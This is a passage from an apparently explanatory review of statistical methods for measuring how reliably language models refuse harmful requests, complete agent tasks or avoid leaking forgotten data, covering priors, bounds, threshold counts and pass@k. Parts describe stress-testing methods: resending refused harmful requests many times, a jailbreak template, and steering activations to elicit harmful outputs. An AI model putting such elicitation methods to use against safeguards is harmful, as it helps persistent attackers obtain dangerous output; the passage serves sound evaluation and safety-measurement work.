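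Reliability engineers have the same problem. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for practitioners, finds no consistent choice of α and β in the field. It mentions one study that used Beta(3, 1) and another that used Beta(7.2, 0.8). For the 0.95 threshold, the first prior would shorten the required run to 56 and the second to 44.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a more cautious approach. The assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate, and the analysis uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares this approach with a beta prior for software that has failed a small number of times. The conservative approach required roughly ten times as many test runs as the beta prior. For some starting beliefs, no number of later successes would be enough after a single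 failure.

Ten times as many runs is impractical for most language model benchmarks, and the least favourable prior may be too pessimistic to be useful. But a pass is weak evidence if it depends on which of two ordinary priors is used. With 40 refusals in 40 runs, the probability that the input clears the threshold is 0.96 under the Jeffreys prior, so it passes, but 0.88 under the uniform prior, so it fails. An evaluator could reasonably require an input to pass under both, which takes 20 more generations.

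### Turning the probability into a decision

The evaluator can pass the input, fail it or keep sampling. Demanding 95% confidence is a convention, and the costs of the two possible mistakes are a better basis for the decision. Let C_pass be the cost of passing an input whose rate is below the threshold, and C_fail the cost of failing an input whose rate is above it. If q is the pass probability, passing has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_pass and failing has an expected cost of qC_fail. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for classifiers, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Here that means passing the input when

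$$q > \frac{C_{\text{pass}}}{C_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{fail}}}$$

If a wrong pass is 19 times as bad as a wrong fail, the cut-off is 0.95. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, and 49 refusals in 50 would be enough to pass. For a request about biological weapons, a wrong pass could be thousands of times as bad as a wrong fail, and a cut-off of 0.95 would be far too low.

Whether to keep sampling depends on how likely new data are to change the decision. Suppose the system has refused 49 times in 50, the prior is uniform and the cost ratio is 19 to 1. The pass probability is 0.73, so the best immediate decision is to fail the input, at an expected cost of 0.73 × C_fail. There is about a 26% chance that another 100 generations would contain at most one failure, which would reverse that decision. On average, the extra generations would lower the expected cost by about 0.2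 × C_fail. If a wrong fail wastes $500 of a developer's time, they are worth up to about $100. Rules for when to stop sampling apply similar reasoning to a whole benchmark.

Evaluators who only want to know how many inputs clear the threshold can add up the pass probabilities to get the expected number, without deciding whether each input passes.

The rule treats every rate below ν as equally bad, which is a weakness. A refusal rate of 0.949 fails just as a rate of 0.5 does, though the second would cause about ten times as many harmful responses. An evaluator who can estimate the harm from each failure should probably skip the threshold and use the posterior mean. After 58 refusals in 58 responses under the uniform prior, the pass probability is 0.95 and the expected failure rate is 1 in 60. If users will send the request 10,000 times, the evaluator should expect about 167 failures and can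 judge whether that is acceptable.

### Who sets the threshold

The calculation doesn't determine ν. Kher and colleagues let the choice depend on the application, and used 0.95 for refusals, 0.9 for tasks done by agents and 0.75 for preferences between two models.

Clinical trials have a more formal process. The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives recommendations on choosing success criteria in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), under this guidance the FDA expects companies to define success in terms of a posterior probability, and it allows purely Bayesian designs if it and the company agree on how the trial should perform.

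Developers testing their own models can often choose the threshold ν themselves. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can usually find a reasonable-sounding value that gives a pass. For example, after 50 refusals in 50 runs under the uniform prior, an input fails at ν = 0.95 but passes at ν = 0.94 with 96% confidence. Publishing ν, the prior and the required confidence before the first run would prevent developers from adjusting the threshold to get a pass.

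### When 0.95 is too low

A refusal rate of 0.95 sounds high, but it allows one failure in every 20 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a formula for the chance of at least one failure when a system receives many queries, each with its own failure probability. For a single input sent N times, it reduces to

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - \theta^N$$

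With θ = 0.95, the chance that the model fails to refuse at least once is 40% over 10 independent attempts and 99.4% over 100. A malicious user can resend a refused request, so a threshold of 0.95 gives little protection against anyone persistent.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, 10,000 times each to five open models at a temperature of 1. Under deterministic decoding, 0.3% to 16.6% of the requests got a harmful response, depending on the model. After 10,000 samples per request, 17.9% to 99.5% had got at least one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

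Many of these requests would pass a 0.95 threshold, since one harmful response in 10,000 is a success rate of 0.9999. Some of the increase may come from the judge. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, then over 10,000 samples it will flag at least one response for 63% of the requests that never get a harmful response. The models are also fairly small, so the percentages may not hold for current leading systems. But for a popular request or a persistent attacker, the evaluator needs a much higher threshold than 0.95.

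Repeated sampling takes many generations to show that an input clears such a threshold. Suppose the evaluator wants a 95% chance that the system produces no failures in N attempts. The required success rate is then 0.95^(1/N), and showing this with 95% confidence under the uniform prior takes about 58N generations in a row without a failure. An input that people will send 1,000 times would therefore need about 58,400 test runs.

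Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of hosted systems usually don't have.

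### A frequentist bound for each input

Evaluators who don't want to choose a prior can instead calculate a bound on each input's rate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, by Yan Scholten, Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn, does this for models trained to forget sensitive information. The behaviour here is leaking that information, so a low rate is good.

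The evaluator sends one question a fixed number of times, n, and counts the leaks, S. The upper bound on the leakage rate is the highest rate at which S or fewer leaks would still have a probability of δ, a small number chosen in advance. This is a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, and it is also a quantile of a beta distribution:

$$\theta_{\text{upper}} = Q_{\text{Beta}}(1-\delta;\ S+1,\ n-S)$$

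If the sample contains no leaks, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). The bound is below the true rate only when the sample contains unusually few leaks, which happens with probability at most δ.

A Bayesian calculation with the prior Beta(1, 0) on the leakage rate would give the same formula. This prior corresponds to one imaginary non-refusal and no imaginary refusals. The uniform prior also adds one imaginary refusal, so it requires 58 straight refusals, while the frequentist test requires 59.

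Scholten and colleagues applied the bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted a leak whenever an answer contained the relevant keyword. Under deterministic decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the material. But with 1,024 samples per question and δ = 0.01, the upper bound on the leakage rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

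An upper bound above 10% doesn't by itself show that a question leaks 10% of the time, because a small sample can give a high bound with no leaks. Here, with 1,024 samples, the bound would be 0.45% if there were no leaks, and it takes roughly 80 leaks to raise it above 10%. So the model gave the keyword in about 8% or more of its answers to these questions. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but deterministic decoding was a poor guide to what the model would reveal.

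Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for judges that score leakage on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound on how often leakage exceeds a given level is the observed frequency plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For the same n and δ, this margin is 4.7 percentage points, so even when no score exceeds the level, the bound is about ten times the 0.45% above. But it holds for every level at once. An evaluator who picks one level in advance can turn the scores into 0s and 1s and use the tighter bound.

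Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance that one fixed prompt produces harmful output. When none of the samples is harmful, the interval's lower end is zero, so it can't show that the prompt is ever dangerous. Their alternative searches the tree of possible outputs for harmful ones and adds up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the judge is right, this total is a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability of harm, so a total above 0.05 means that the prompt definitely fails a 0.95 threshold. The search can never show that a prompt passes, because it may have missed other harmful outputs. It also requires access to the model's internals.

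### What each guarantee means

The frequentist and Bayesian approaches give similar numbers but support different claims. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) contrasts these claims for software that has passed every test. A frequentist can claim that software with a failure rate worse than the required limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. A Bayesian can claim a stated probability that the failure rate is within the limit, given the assessor's prior and the results.

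The frequentist guarantee is that at most 5% of bad inputs will pass, which doesn't mean that 95% of the inputs that pass are good. If a benchmark has 1,000 inputs that all have a refusal rate of 0.94, about 26 of them will produce 59 refusals in a row and pass. Every one of those passes will be wrong, but the guarantee still holds because only 2.6% of the bad inputs passed.

The Bayesian calculation does worse on this benchmark. Under the uniform prior, it gives each of those 26 inputs a 95% probability of exceeding the threshold, but none of them does. Its probabilities are right on average only if the rates in the benchmark are spread roughly as the prior assumes. When they are, the evaluator can use the pass probability to see how likely an input is to be good enough, which is what they want to know. The frequentist bound doesn't give that probability.

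The frequentist guarantee also limits only one kind of mistake, passing an input that is below the threshold. An input with a refusal rate of 0.99 is well above the threshold, but it has a 45% chance of not passing, because a single non-refusal in 59 runs fails it.

The methods also differ when the evaluator looks at the results before deciding how much to sample. Kher and colleagues point out that the posterior remains valid in this case, whereas standard frequentist intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose an evaluator runs an input 59 times and passes it if there are no failures. If there is exactly one failure, the evaluator continues to 93 runs and passes the input if there are no more. Each test has an error rate below 5% when used alone, but together they wrongly pass an input with a rate of exactly 0.95 about 7.5% of the time.

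Neither guarantee holds under selective reporting. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* notes that developers may already have adjusted a system to pass the test. If a developer tries 20 versions of a system, each with a true refusal rate of 0.95 on some input, there is a 63% chance that at least one version produces 59 straight refusals. An evaluator who sees only that version's results will calculate a pass probability of 0.95 under the uniform prior, and cannot tell from the count that there were 19 other versions.

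## Counting the inputs that clear the threshold

A developer or regulator usually wants one number for a whole benchmark. One such number is the threshold count, which is the number of inputs whose behaviour rate exceeds ν. For example, it could be the number of harmful requests that a system refuses more than 95% of the time. The evaluator can't observe this count directly because the rates are unknown, but already has a pass probability for each input and can use these to calculate the probability of each possible count.

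### A sum of unequal coin flips

Write $q_m$ for the pass probability of input m. As far as the evaluator knows, this input adds 1 to the count with probability $q_m$ and 0 otherwise, like a coin that lands heads with probability $q_m$. The threshold count W is the number of heads among all M coins:

$$W = \sum_{m=1}^{M} I(\theta_m > \nu)$$

Here I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. If every coin had the same chance of heads, W would follow the ordinary binomial distribution. Pass probabilities differ from input to input, so W follows the Poisson binomial distribution, which covers sums of independent coin flips with unequal chances. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, survey its properties and list uses in reliability analysis, survey sampling, finance and engineering. Its mean and variance are simple sums:

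$$E[W] = \sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(W) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m(1-q_m)$$

An input with a pass probability of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the variance of the count, the most any input can add, while one with a pass probability of 0.99 adds only about 0.01. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from borderline inputs.

The formula for the mean holds whether or not the coins are independent, but the variance and the full distribution require independence. Longjohn and colleagues ensure independence by giving each input its own prior, so results on one input don't affect the posterior for another.

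Exact probabilities for each count take more work than the mean. A count of 94 out of 100 could come from any of about 1.2 billion different sets of inputs. A simple recursion avoids listing them, by adding one input at a time. Let $P_m(k)$ be the probability that exactly k of the first m inputs clear the threshold. To reach k after input m, either k − 1 earlier inputs cleared it and input m does too, or k earlier inputs cleared it and input m doesn't:

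$$P_m(k) = q_m\,P_{m-1}(k-1) + (1-q_m)\,P_{m-1}(k)$$

The calculation starts from $P_0(0) = 1$, because the count is zero when there are no inputs. *Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for agent-based models of disease transmission* (2021) derives the same recursion and notes that the work grows with the square of the number of coins (here, inputs). For 100 inputs that is about 5,000 small steps, which a computer does almost instantly. *A simple and fast method for computing the Poisson binomial distribution function* (Biscarri, Zhao and Brunner, 2018) gives efficient methods for longer lists.

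### A four-input example

Suppose a benchmark has four harmful requests, and the evaluator runs each 50 times. The system refuses the first two every time, the third 49 times and the fourth 40 times. With the Jeffreys prior and ν = 0.95, the pass probabilities are 0.977, 0.977, 0.836 and 0.00007.

After the first input, the count is 1 with probability 0.977 and 0 with probability 0.023. After the second, the count is 2 with probability 0.977 × 0.977 = 0.954 and 1 with probability 2 × 0.977 × 0.023 = 0.045. After the third, the count is 2 with probability 0.045 × 0.836 + 0.954 × 0.164 = 0.195. The table shows every step.

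| Inputs included | Count 0 | Count 1 | Count 2 | Count 3 | Count 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.023 | 0.977 | | | |
| First two | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.954 | | |
| First three | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.195 | 0.797 | |
| All four | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.195 | 0.797 | 0.00006 |

The most probable count is 3, and there is a 99.2% chance that at least two inputs clear the threshold. The expected count is 0.977 + 0.977 + 0.836 + 0.00007 = 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Most of the uncertainty comes from the third input, which has a 0.836 probability of clearing the threshold. The fourth adds almost nothing to the expected count, because a rate above 0.95 is very unlikely after 40 refusals in 50.

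Using the ordinary binomial distribution with the average of the four pass probabilities, 0.70, would give the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.92, more than twice the correct value. The error is largest when the evaluator is sure about most inputs, as here, because the average doesn't show that most of the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

Another shortcut, counting the inputs whose pass probability is above 0.5, can overstate the expected threshold count. It works in this example, where it gives 3. But suppose a benchmark has 100 inputs and the system refuses each of them 48 times in 50. Every pass probability is then 0.59, so the shortcut gives 100, while the expected threshold count is 59.

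### Publishing a list of passes

Sometimes a total isn't enough. A developer may want to publish a list of the requests that the system refuses reliably, or stop working on them. Any such list may contain mistakes, and the pass probabilities give the expected number. If S is the set of inputs on the list, then

$$E[\text{wrongly passed}] = \sum_{m \in S} (1 - q_m)$$

In the four-input example, a list of the first three inputs has 0.023 + 0.023 + 0.164 = 0.21 expected mistakes, or 7% of the list. Requiring a pass probability of at least 0.95 removes the third input and lowers the expected number of mistakes to 0.05, but it leaves out an input that has an 84% chance of clearing the threshold.

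A long list of inputs can contain mistakes even when each input meets a high standard. If the system refuses each of 100 requests 50 times out of 50, each request has a pass probability of 0.977. The expected number of mistakes in a list of all 100 is then 2.3, and the chance that there are none is only about 10%. An evaluator who publishes this list shouldn't claim that the system refuses every request on it more than 95% of the time.

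The evaluator can instead limit the expected share of mistakes on the list, which statisticians call the Bayesian false discovery rate. They sort the inputs from highest to lowest pass probability and add them to the list in that order, stopping before the expected share of mistakes exceeds the limit. In the example, all three inputs go on the list with a limit of 10%, but only the first two do with a limit of 5%.

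This rule gives longer lists, but a list with many strong entries can include a weak one. If the system refuses each of 20 requests 50 times out of 50 and another request 48 times out of 50, the expected share of mistakes in the full list of 21 is 4.2%. The list meets the 5% limit even though the last entry has a 41% chance of being wrong. Publishing each pass probability next to its input would keep readers from trusting all the entries equally.

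### The four case studies

Longjohn and colleagues calculated threshold counts for JailbreakBench and MT-Bench. In the extended version, Kher and colleagues added ALFWorld and GAIA. The table gives the main settings. All four case studies used a sampling temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

| | JailbreakBench | MT-Bench | ALFWorld | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 harmful requests | 80 opening questions | 15 household tasks | 27 of the easiest (Level 1) questions |
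| System | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini against GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning | GPT-5.4 nano, without reasoning |
| Label 1 | Refusal | Judge prefers GPT-4o mini | Task completed | Correct answer |
| Judge | Phrase matching and a manual check | GPT-4.1 mini | Task completion in the simulator | Correctness of the final answer |
| Threshold ν | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prior | Jeffreys | Uniform | Jeffreys, in the sequential runs | Jeffreys, in the sequential runs |
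| Generations per input | 50 | 50 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 |

For JailbreakBench, the researchers put each request into a fixed template that pressed the model to comply. They marked any output containing a standard refusal phrase as a refusal and checked the rest by hand.

On MT-Bench, one generation is a pair of answers, one from each model. The judge model compares them using deterministic decoding and can declare a tie. A tie gets the label 0, so the behaviour rate is the chance that the judge strictly prefers GPT-4o mini's answer. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4.1 nano is better, since many comparisons could be ties.

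The ALFWorld tasks include putting a book on a side table and heating an egg before placing it on a counter. After seeing one worked example, the agent reads a text description of its surroundings, chooses an action and repeats this until it finishes or fails. GAIA questions also take several steps, and the agent searches the live web, so its results can differ between runs even if the model makes the same choices. Repeated runs are well suited to agents because a small mistake early in a task can ruin the rest of it.

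The models are all small, and the two in the earlier case studies date from 2024 and 2025. Kher and colleagues chose them to demonstrate the method cheaply. The results don't estimate how current leading systems behave, and 15 or 27 tasks would be too few to do so anyway.

The next table compares the most probable number of inputs that clear the threshold with the number of successes in a single run. For JailbreakBench and MT-Bench, the single run used deterministic decoding.

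| Benchmark | Successes in a single run | Most probable threshold count |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 94 |
| MT-Bench | 41 of 80 | 23 |
| GAIA | 17 of 27 | 6 |

On ALFWorld, the deterministic run completed 11 of the 15 tasks.

Chance in the sampled generations is unlikely to explain the large gaps on MT-Bench and GAIA. The mean of a Poisson binomial distribution is always within 1 of its most probable value, so the expected count is below 24 on MT-Bench and below 7 on GAIA. Given these limits, a standard inequality for sums of independent coin flips shows that the threshold count has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being as high as the single-run figure on either benchmark, whatever the individual pass probabilities are. This assumes that the model's assumptions, including its priors, hold.

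### Does a single run overstate reliability?

Kher and colleagues read these gaps as evidence that a single run overstates how reliable a system is. That is true if a reader takes "17 of 27 correct" to mean that the system can reliably answer 17 questions. But the expected number of successes in one run is the sum of the behaviour rates, while the threshold count is the number of rates above ν. These two numbers can differ greatly even when both are measured perfectly.

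Consider four imaginary benchmarks, each with 100 inputs and an average refusal rate of about 0.9. Suppose the evaluator knows every rate exactly.

| Refusal rates | Expected refusals in one run | Inputs with a rate above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 0.90 | 90 | 0 |
| 80 at 0.96, 20 at 0.66 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 at 1, 10 at 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 93 at 0.96, 7 at 0.10 | 90 | 93 |

A single run gives about 90 refusals in every case, which matches the average rate. The threshold count ranges from 0 to 93 across these cases. In the last case, the single run would understate the number of reliable inputs. In general, an average rate of 0.9 over 100 inputs is compatible with any threshold count from 0 to 94.

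Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Pass@k* that the average rate equals the area under a curve showing the share of inputs with a rate of at least τ, for every τ from 0 to 1. An input with a rate of 0.6 counts at every threshold up to 0.6, so it adds 0.6 to the area before the total is divided by the number of inputs. A single run estimates the average height of this curve, while the threshold count gives its height at one point. The curve never rises as τ increases, so its height at a demanding threshold is usually below the average, although the last row of the table shows an exception.

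On MT-Bench, the deterministic result and the threshold count are both correct, but they measure different things. The estimated average preference rate was about 0.52, which implies about 42 wins in a single pass over 80 questions, and the deterministic run gave 41. The count of 23 is lower because it includes only questions with a preference rate above 0.75. Two evenly matched models would split the wins about equally, but there might be few questions on which either one wins more than three-quarters of the time.

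The GAIA numbers are also compatible with a typical single run. If the agent answered 6 questions correctly 98% of the time and the other 21 questions 53% of the time, it would average 17 correct answers per run, and individual runs would vary by about two in either direction. We can't tell from the two reported numbers whether the actual run was lucky, but they suggest that the agent gets many of these questions right on some attempts and wrong on others.

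JailbreakBench gives better support for the idea that the single run missed something. Kher and colleagues stored at least 100 generations for each request, and the observed refusal rate across all generations was above 0.95 for 95 of the 100 requests. Under deterministic decoding, the model refused all but two requests. So there were at least three requests that the model refused in the deterministic run but didn't refuse in at least 5% of samples. The most probable count, based on 50 generations per request, is slightly lower at 94, partly because of the limited data and the prior. Even if all 5,000 generations were refusals, the most probable count would be 98.

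For a product that uses deterministic decoding, though, every rate is 0 or 1, so 98 is the correct number of inputs that clear the threshold, whatever the value of ν.

A single deterministic run doesn't always overstate reliability, and can even give a lower number than a fairly strict threshold. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models that are now old on LiveMathBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with 48 runs per problem. They used these runs to estimate how often a model would get at least a given share of 16 runs right. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved 67.7% of the problems under deterministic decoding. It scored 72.3% when it had to get at least three-quarters of the 16 runs right, and 54.5% when it had to get all of them right.

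The case studies suggest that people often misinterpret a single run, and that deterministic decoding can hide failures that appear in sampled output. Most of the gap between the two columns can come from the choice of ν, so its size doesn't measure either problem. An evaluator can check whether a single run was misleading by comparing it with the estimated average rate. The threshold count then adds information about how many inputs the system handles reliably.

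### Other threshold summaries

Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ. They estimate it from observed frequencies, without a prior. Cover@τ is the threshold count divided by the number of inputs, except that it also includes inputs whose rate is exactly τ.

They are mainly interested in comparing models at several thresholds, because the ranking can change. They trained the same small open model with several reinforcement-learning methods, then tested each version on integration problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The GRPO method gave the highest average success rate, 59.7%, against 58.6% for KL-Cov, a variant intended to keep the model's outputs more diverse. GRPO also cleared the threshold on more problems at τ = 0.2 (66% against 62%), but KL-Cov cleared it on more at τ = 0.8 (56.3% against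 48.7%). The averages barely show that KL-Cov solved more problems reliably, though it solved fewer at least occasionally.

A whole curve is more informative than one count and makes it harder to pick a flattering threshold. The Bayesian method can produce the curve without extra samples by recalculating the pass probabilities for each threshold. The same area rule holds, so the area under the expected curve equals the posterior mean of the benchmark mean.

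Many evaluations report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over problems. Dragoi and colleagues show that this is a weighted average of the Cover@τ curve, with the weights following a Beta(1, k) distribution. If G(τ) is the share of problems with a rate of at least τ, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

For k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.05. Pass@100 therefore mostly measures how many problems a model can solve now and then. On problems with few possible answers, lucky guesses alone can raise pass@100 close to 1.

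Safety evaluators often need the opposite, the chance that a system refuses in all k attempts. The same argument gives a similar formula with weights concentrated near 1:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m^k = \int_0^1 k\,\tau^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

For k = 100, more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds above 0.95. So if an attacker picks one of the inputs at random and tries it 100 times, the system's chance of withstanding all 100 tries depends almost entirely on the part of the curve above 0.95. Two systems with the same threshold count at 0.95 can still differ greatly in how often they withstand such an attacker.

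Liu and colleagues use G-Pass@k, which falls between a threshold count and a prediction. It is the probability that at least a share τ of k runs will be correct, averaged over problems. With k = 16 and τ = 1, a problem with a success rate of 0.95 contributes 0.44, and one with a rate of 0.99 contributes 0.85. A threshold count at ν = 0.9 would count both as 1. As k grows, the threshold gets sharper, and for τ below 1 G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ, unless a problem's success rate is exactly τ.

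This gradual scoring avoids treating rates of 0.949 and 0.951 as completely different. It also has a direct meaning for someone who will run a task 16 times. But the result depends on k as well as τ, so scores computed with different values of k aren't comparable.

Threshold counts also work for judges that give ratings instead of yes-or-no labels. Kher and colleagues replace the beta prior with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to several categories. If the judge rates answers from 1 to 5, the rate of ratings of at least 4 still has a beta distribution, so the evaluator can calculate the threshold count in the same way. The prior needs some care, because giving each of the five ratings a parameter of 1 produces a Beta(2, 3) prior for this rate instead of a uniform one. Under the Beta(2, 3) prior, the chance that the rate exceeds 0.95 before any data is 0.0005, compared with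 0.05 under the uniform prior.

### Counting without a prior

The simplest estimate of the threshold count is the number of inputs whose observed fraction is above ν. It needs no prior, but many inputs can fall on the wrong side of ν by chance. Suppose ν is 0.95, all 100 inputs have a refusal rate of 0.94, and the evaluator runs each one 50 times. On average, 42 of them will have an observed fraction above ν, although the true count is zero. The expected count under the Jeffreys prior is about as far off in this case.

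In the agent case studies, the simple count and the expected count from the posterior still differed after 20 generations per input, by 1.42 on GAIA and 0.32 on ALFWorld. With a threshold of ν = 0.9, an input with 18 successes in 20 adds nothing to the simple count, because its success rate of 0.9 isn't above the threshold. Under the Jeffreys prior, it adds 0.46 to the expected count. An input with 19 successes adds 1 to the simple count and 0.76 to the expected count.

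*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives a frequentist interval for the share of inputs whose rate is at or above a threshold. The method starts with the observed share of inputs that have at least k successes, for a range of values of k. It then keeps every possible distribution of rates that predicts shares close enough to the observed ones. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest share at or above the threshold among these distributions.

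The Poisson binomial variance determines what counts as close enough. If half of the inputs have a rate of 0 and half have a rate of 1, every repeat of the evaluation gives the same results, with no sampling noise. A formula that treats the inputs as a random sample from a larger population would add noise from the choice of inputs, which is fixed in a benchmark.

The resulting interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever the rates are. Ye also tested a common alternative, the bootstrap, which resamples the inputs and recalculates the share from their observed fractions. The simulations used a smoothed version of the share of problems a model can ever solve as the target, and the bootstrap's coverage was clearly below 95% in 41 of 135 settings.

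Ye applied the method to two small models, using 128 answers to each of 1,060 mathematics problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the share of problems with a success rate of at least 0.5 was between 56.9% and 65.3%. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is the same model trained further with reinforcement learning, it was between 67.0% and 72.4%. The interval for the difference ran from 1.5 to 15.6 percentage points, so the further training increased the share of problems that the model solves at least half the time.

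The guarantee makes these intervals wide. In simulations, the constraints behind them failed in at most 0.2% of draws, although the method allows 5%. Even with more than 1,000 problems and 128 runs of each, the interval for the first model is over 8 percentage points wide. A Poisson binomial distribution from the same data would probably look much more precise, but some of that precision would come from the priors.

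## The average rate and the lowest rate

The average behaviour rate shows how often the system fails overall, and the lowest rate shows how often it fails on its worst input. The threshold count shows only how many inputs the system handles reliably. The evaluator can estimate both rates from the posteriors they already have, by formula or by simulation.

### Simulating a whole benchmark

In the earlier four-input benchmark, the system refused 50, 50, 49 and 40 times out of 50. Under the Jeffreys prior, the posteriors are Beta(50.5, 0.5) for the first two inputs, Beta(49.5, 1.5) for the third and Beta(40.5, 10.5) for the fourth. A computer draws one random rate from each posterior, and might get 0.997, 0.985, 0.962 and 0.812. If those were the true rates, the average would be 0.939, the lowest rate would be 0.812, and three inputs would exceed a threshold of 0.95.

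The computer then repeats the draw many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Longjohn and colleagues use 10,000 repeats, which give 10,000 plausible values for each summary. When the values are sorted, a 95% credible interval runs from about the 250th to the 9,750th. The share of values above a given level estimates the probability that the summary exceeds that level.

The simulation needs no further calls to the system, because it only draws random numbers from the beta distributions. In Excel, BETA.INV(RAND(), 40.5, 10.5) gives one draw for the fourth input. For 80 inputs, 10,000 repeats take 800,000 random numbers, which a laptop can produce almost instantly. Another 50 generations per input would take 4,000 more requests to the system, and the judge would have to label each generation.

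Extra draws reduce only the simulation error, which is already about 0.3 percentage points for a probability near 0.9. The evaluator needs to collect more generations to narrow the credible interval.

Of these summaries, only the average can be calculated from the posterior means without the simulation. Calculating the threshold count that way can overstate it, for example, just as counting the pass probabilities above 0.5 can.

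Simulation also handles summaries that have no convenient formula, such as the average rate of the ten worst inputs.

### The benchmark mean

The benchmark mean, $\bar\theta$, is the average of the behaviour rates over all M inputs. Its expected value and variance have exact formulas. If $\mu_m$ is the posterior mean for input m, then

$$E[\bar\theta] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar\theta) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mu_m(1-\mu_m)}{\alpha_m+\beta_m+n_m+1}$$

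As with the threshold count, the formula for the variance requires the posteriors to be independent. In the four-input example, the expected benchmark mean is 0.936 and the standard deviation is 0.016. With dozens of inputs, the distribution is close to normal, so the expected value plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations gives a good 95% interval.

The average rate across a benchmark is much easier to estimate than the rate on any single input, because errors on different inputs partly cancel. With 50 comparisons for each of the 80 MT-Bench questions, Longjohn and colleagues found a 95% credible interval of 51% to 53% for the average rate at which the judge preferred GPT-4o mini. A single sampled pass over the same questions could be off by as much as 11 points at the same level of confidence.

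The choice of model seems to matter on about half the questions, even though the average is 52%. GPT-4o mini had more than a 75% chance of winning on about 23 questions and reliably lost on about 20 others, though some of those may be ties. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that the two models are interchangeable.

The agent was lucky in its single run on GAIA. It got 17 of 27 questions right, or 63%, but Kher and colleagues estimate its average success rate at 54%, so a typical run would get 14 or 15 right. The prior can't have caused the gap, because with 20 generations per question, neither the uniform nor the Jeffreys prior would move an average near 54% by even half a percentage point.

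The single run was somewhat lucky. If the agent could answer 6 of the questions 98% of the time and the other 21 about 41% of the time, it would average about 14.5 correct answers per run and would score at least 17 in roughly one run in five. Luck therefore accounts for only two or three of the 11 questions between the single-run score of 17 and the threshold count of 6. The 0.9 threshold accounts for the rest.

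### The lowest rate

For safety, the worst input can matter more than the average, because an attacker can choose which request to send. The lowest rate exceeds some level t only if every input's rate does. When the posteriors are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities:

$$P(\min_m \theta_m > t) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\theta_m > t) = \prod_{m=1}^{M}\left[1 - F_{\text{Beta}}(t;\ \alpha_m + r_m,\ \beta_m + n_m - r_m)\right]$$

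With t = 0.95, the factors are the pass probabilities from the previous section, and their product is the chance that all M inputs have rates above the threshold. In the four-input example, this chance is 0.00006, because the fourth input almost certainly has a rate below 0.95. Without that input, it would be 0.797. Computing the product for other values of t gives the distribution of the lowest rate. In this example, its median is about 0.80.

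On JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues found a 0.9 probability that GPT-4o mini refuses at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. Someone who found such a request would nearly always get an answer on the first try. The average refusal rate doesn't show this. It was at least 90%, since the observed rate was above 95% on 95 of the 100 requests.

On ALFWorld, there was a 0.9 probability that the agent succeeds on at least 3% of attempts at even the hardest of the 15 household tasks. This is some evidence that the agent can sometimes complete every task, but an agent that fails a task 97% of the time is still useless for that task in practice.

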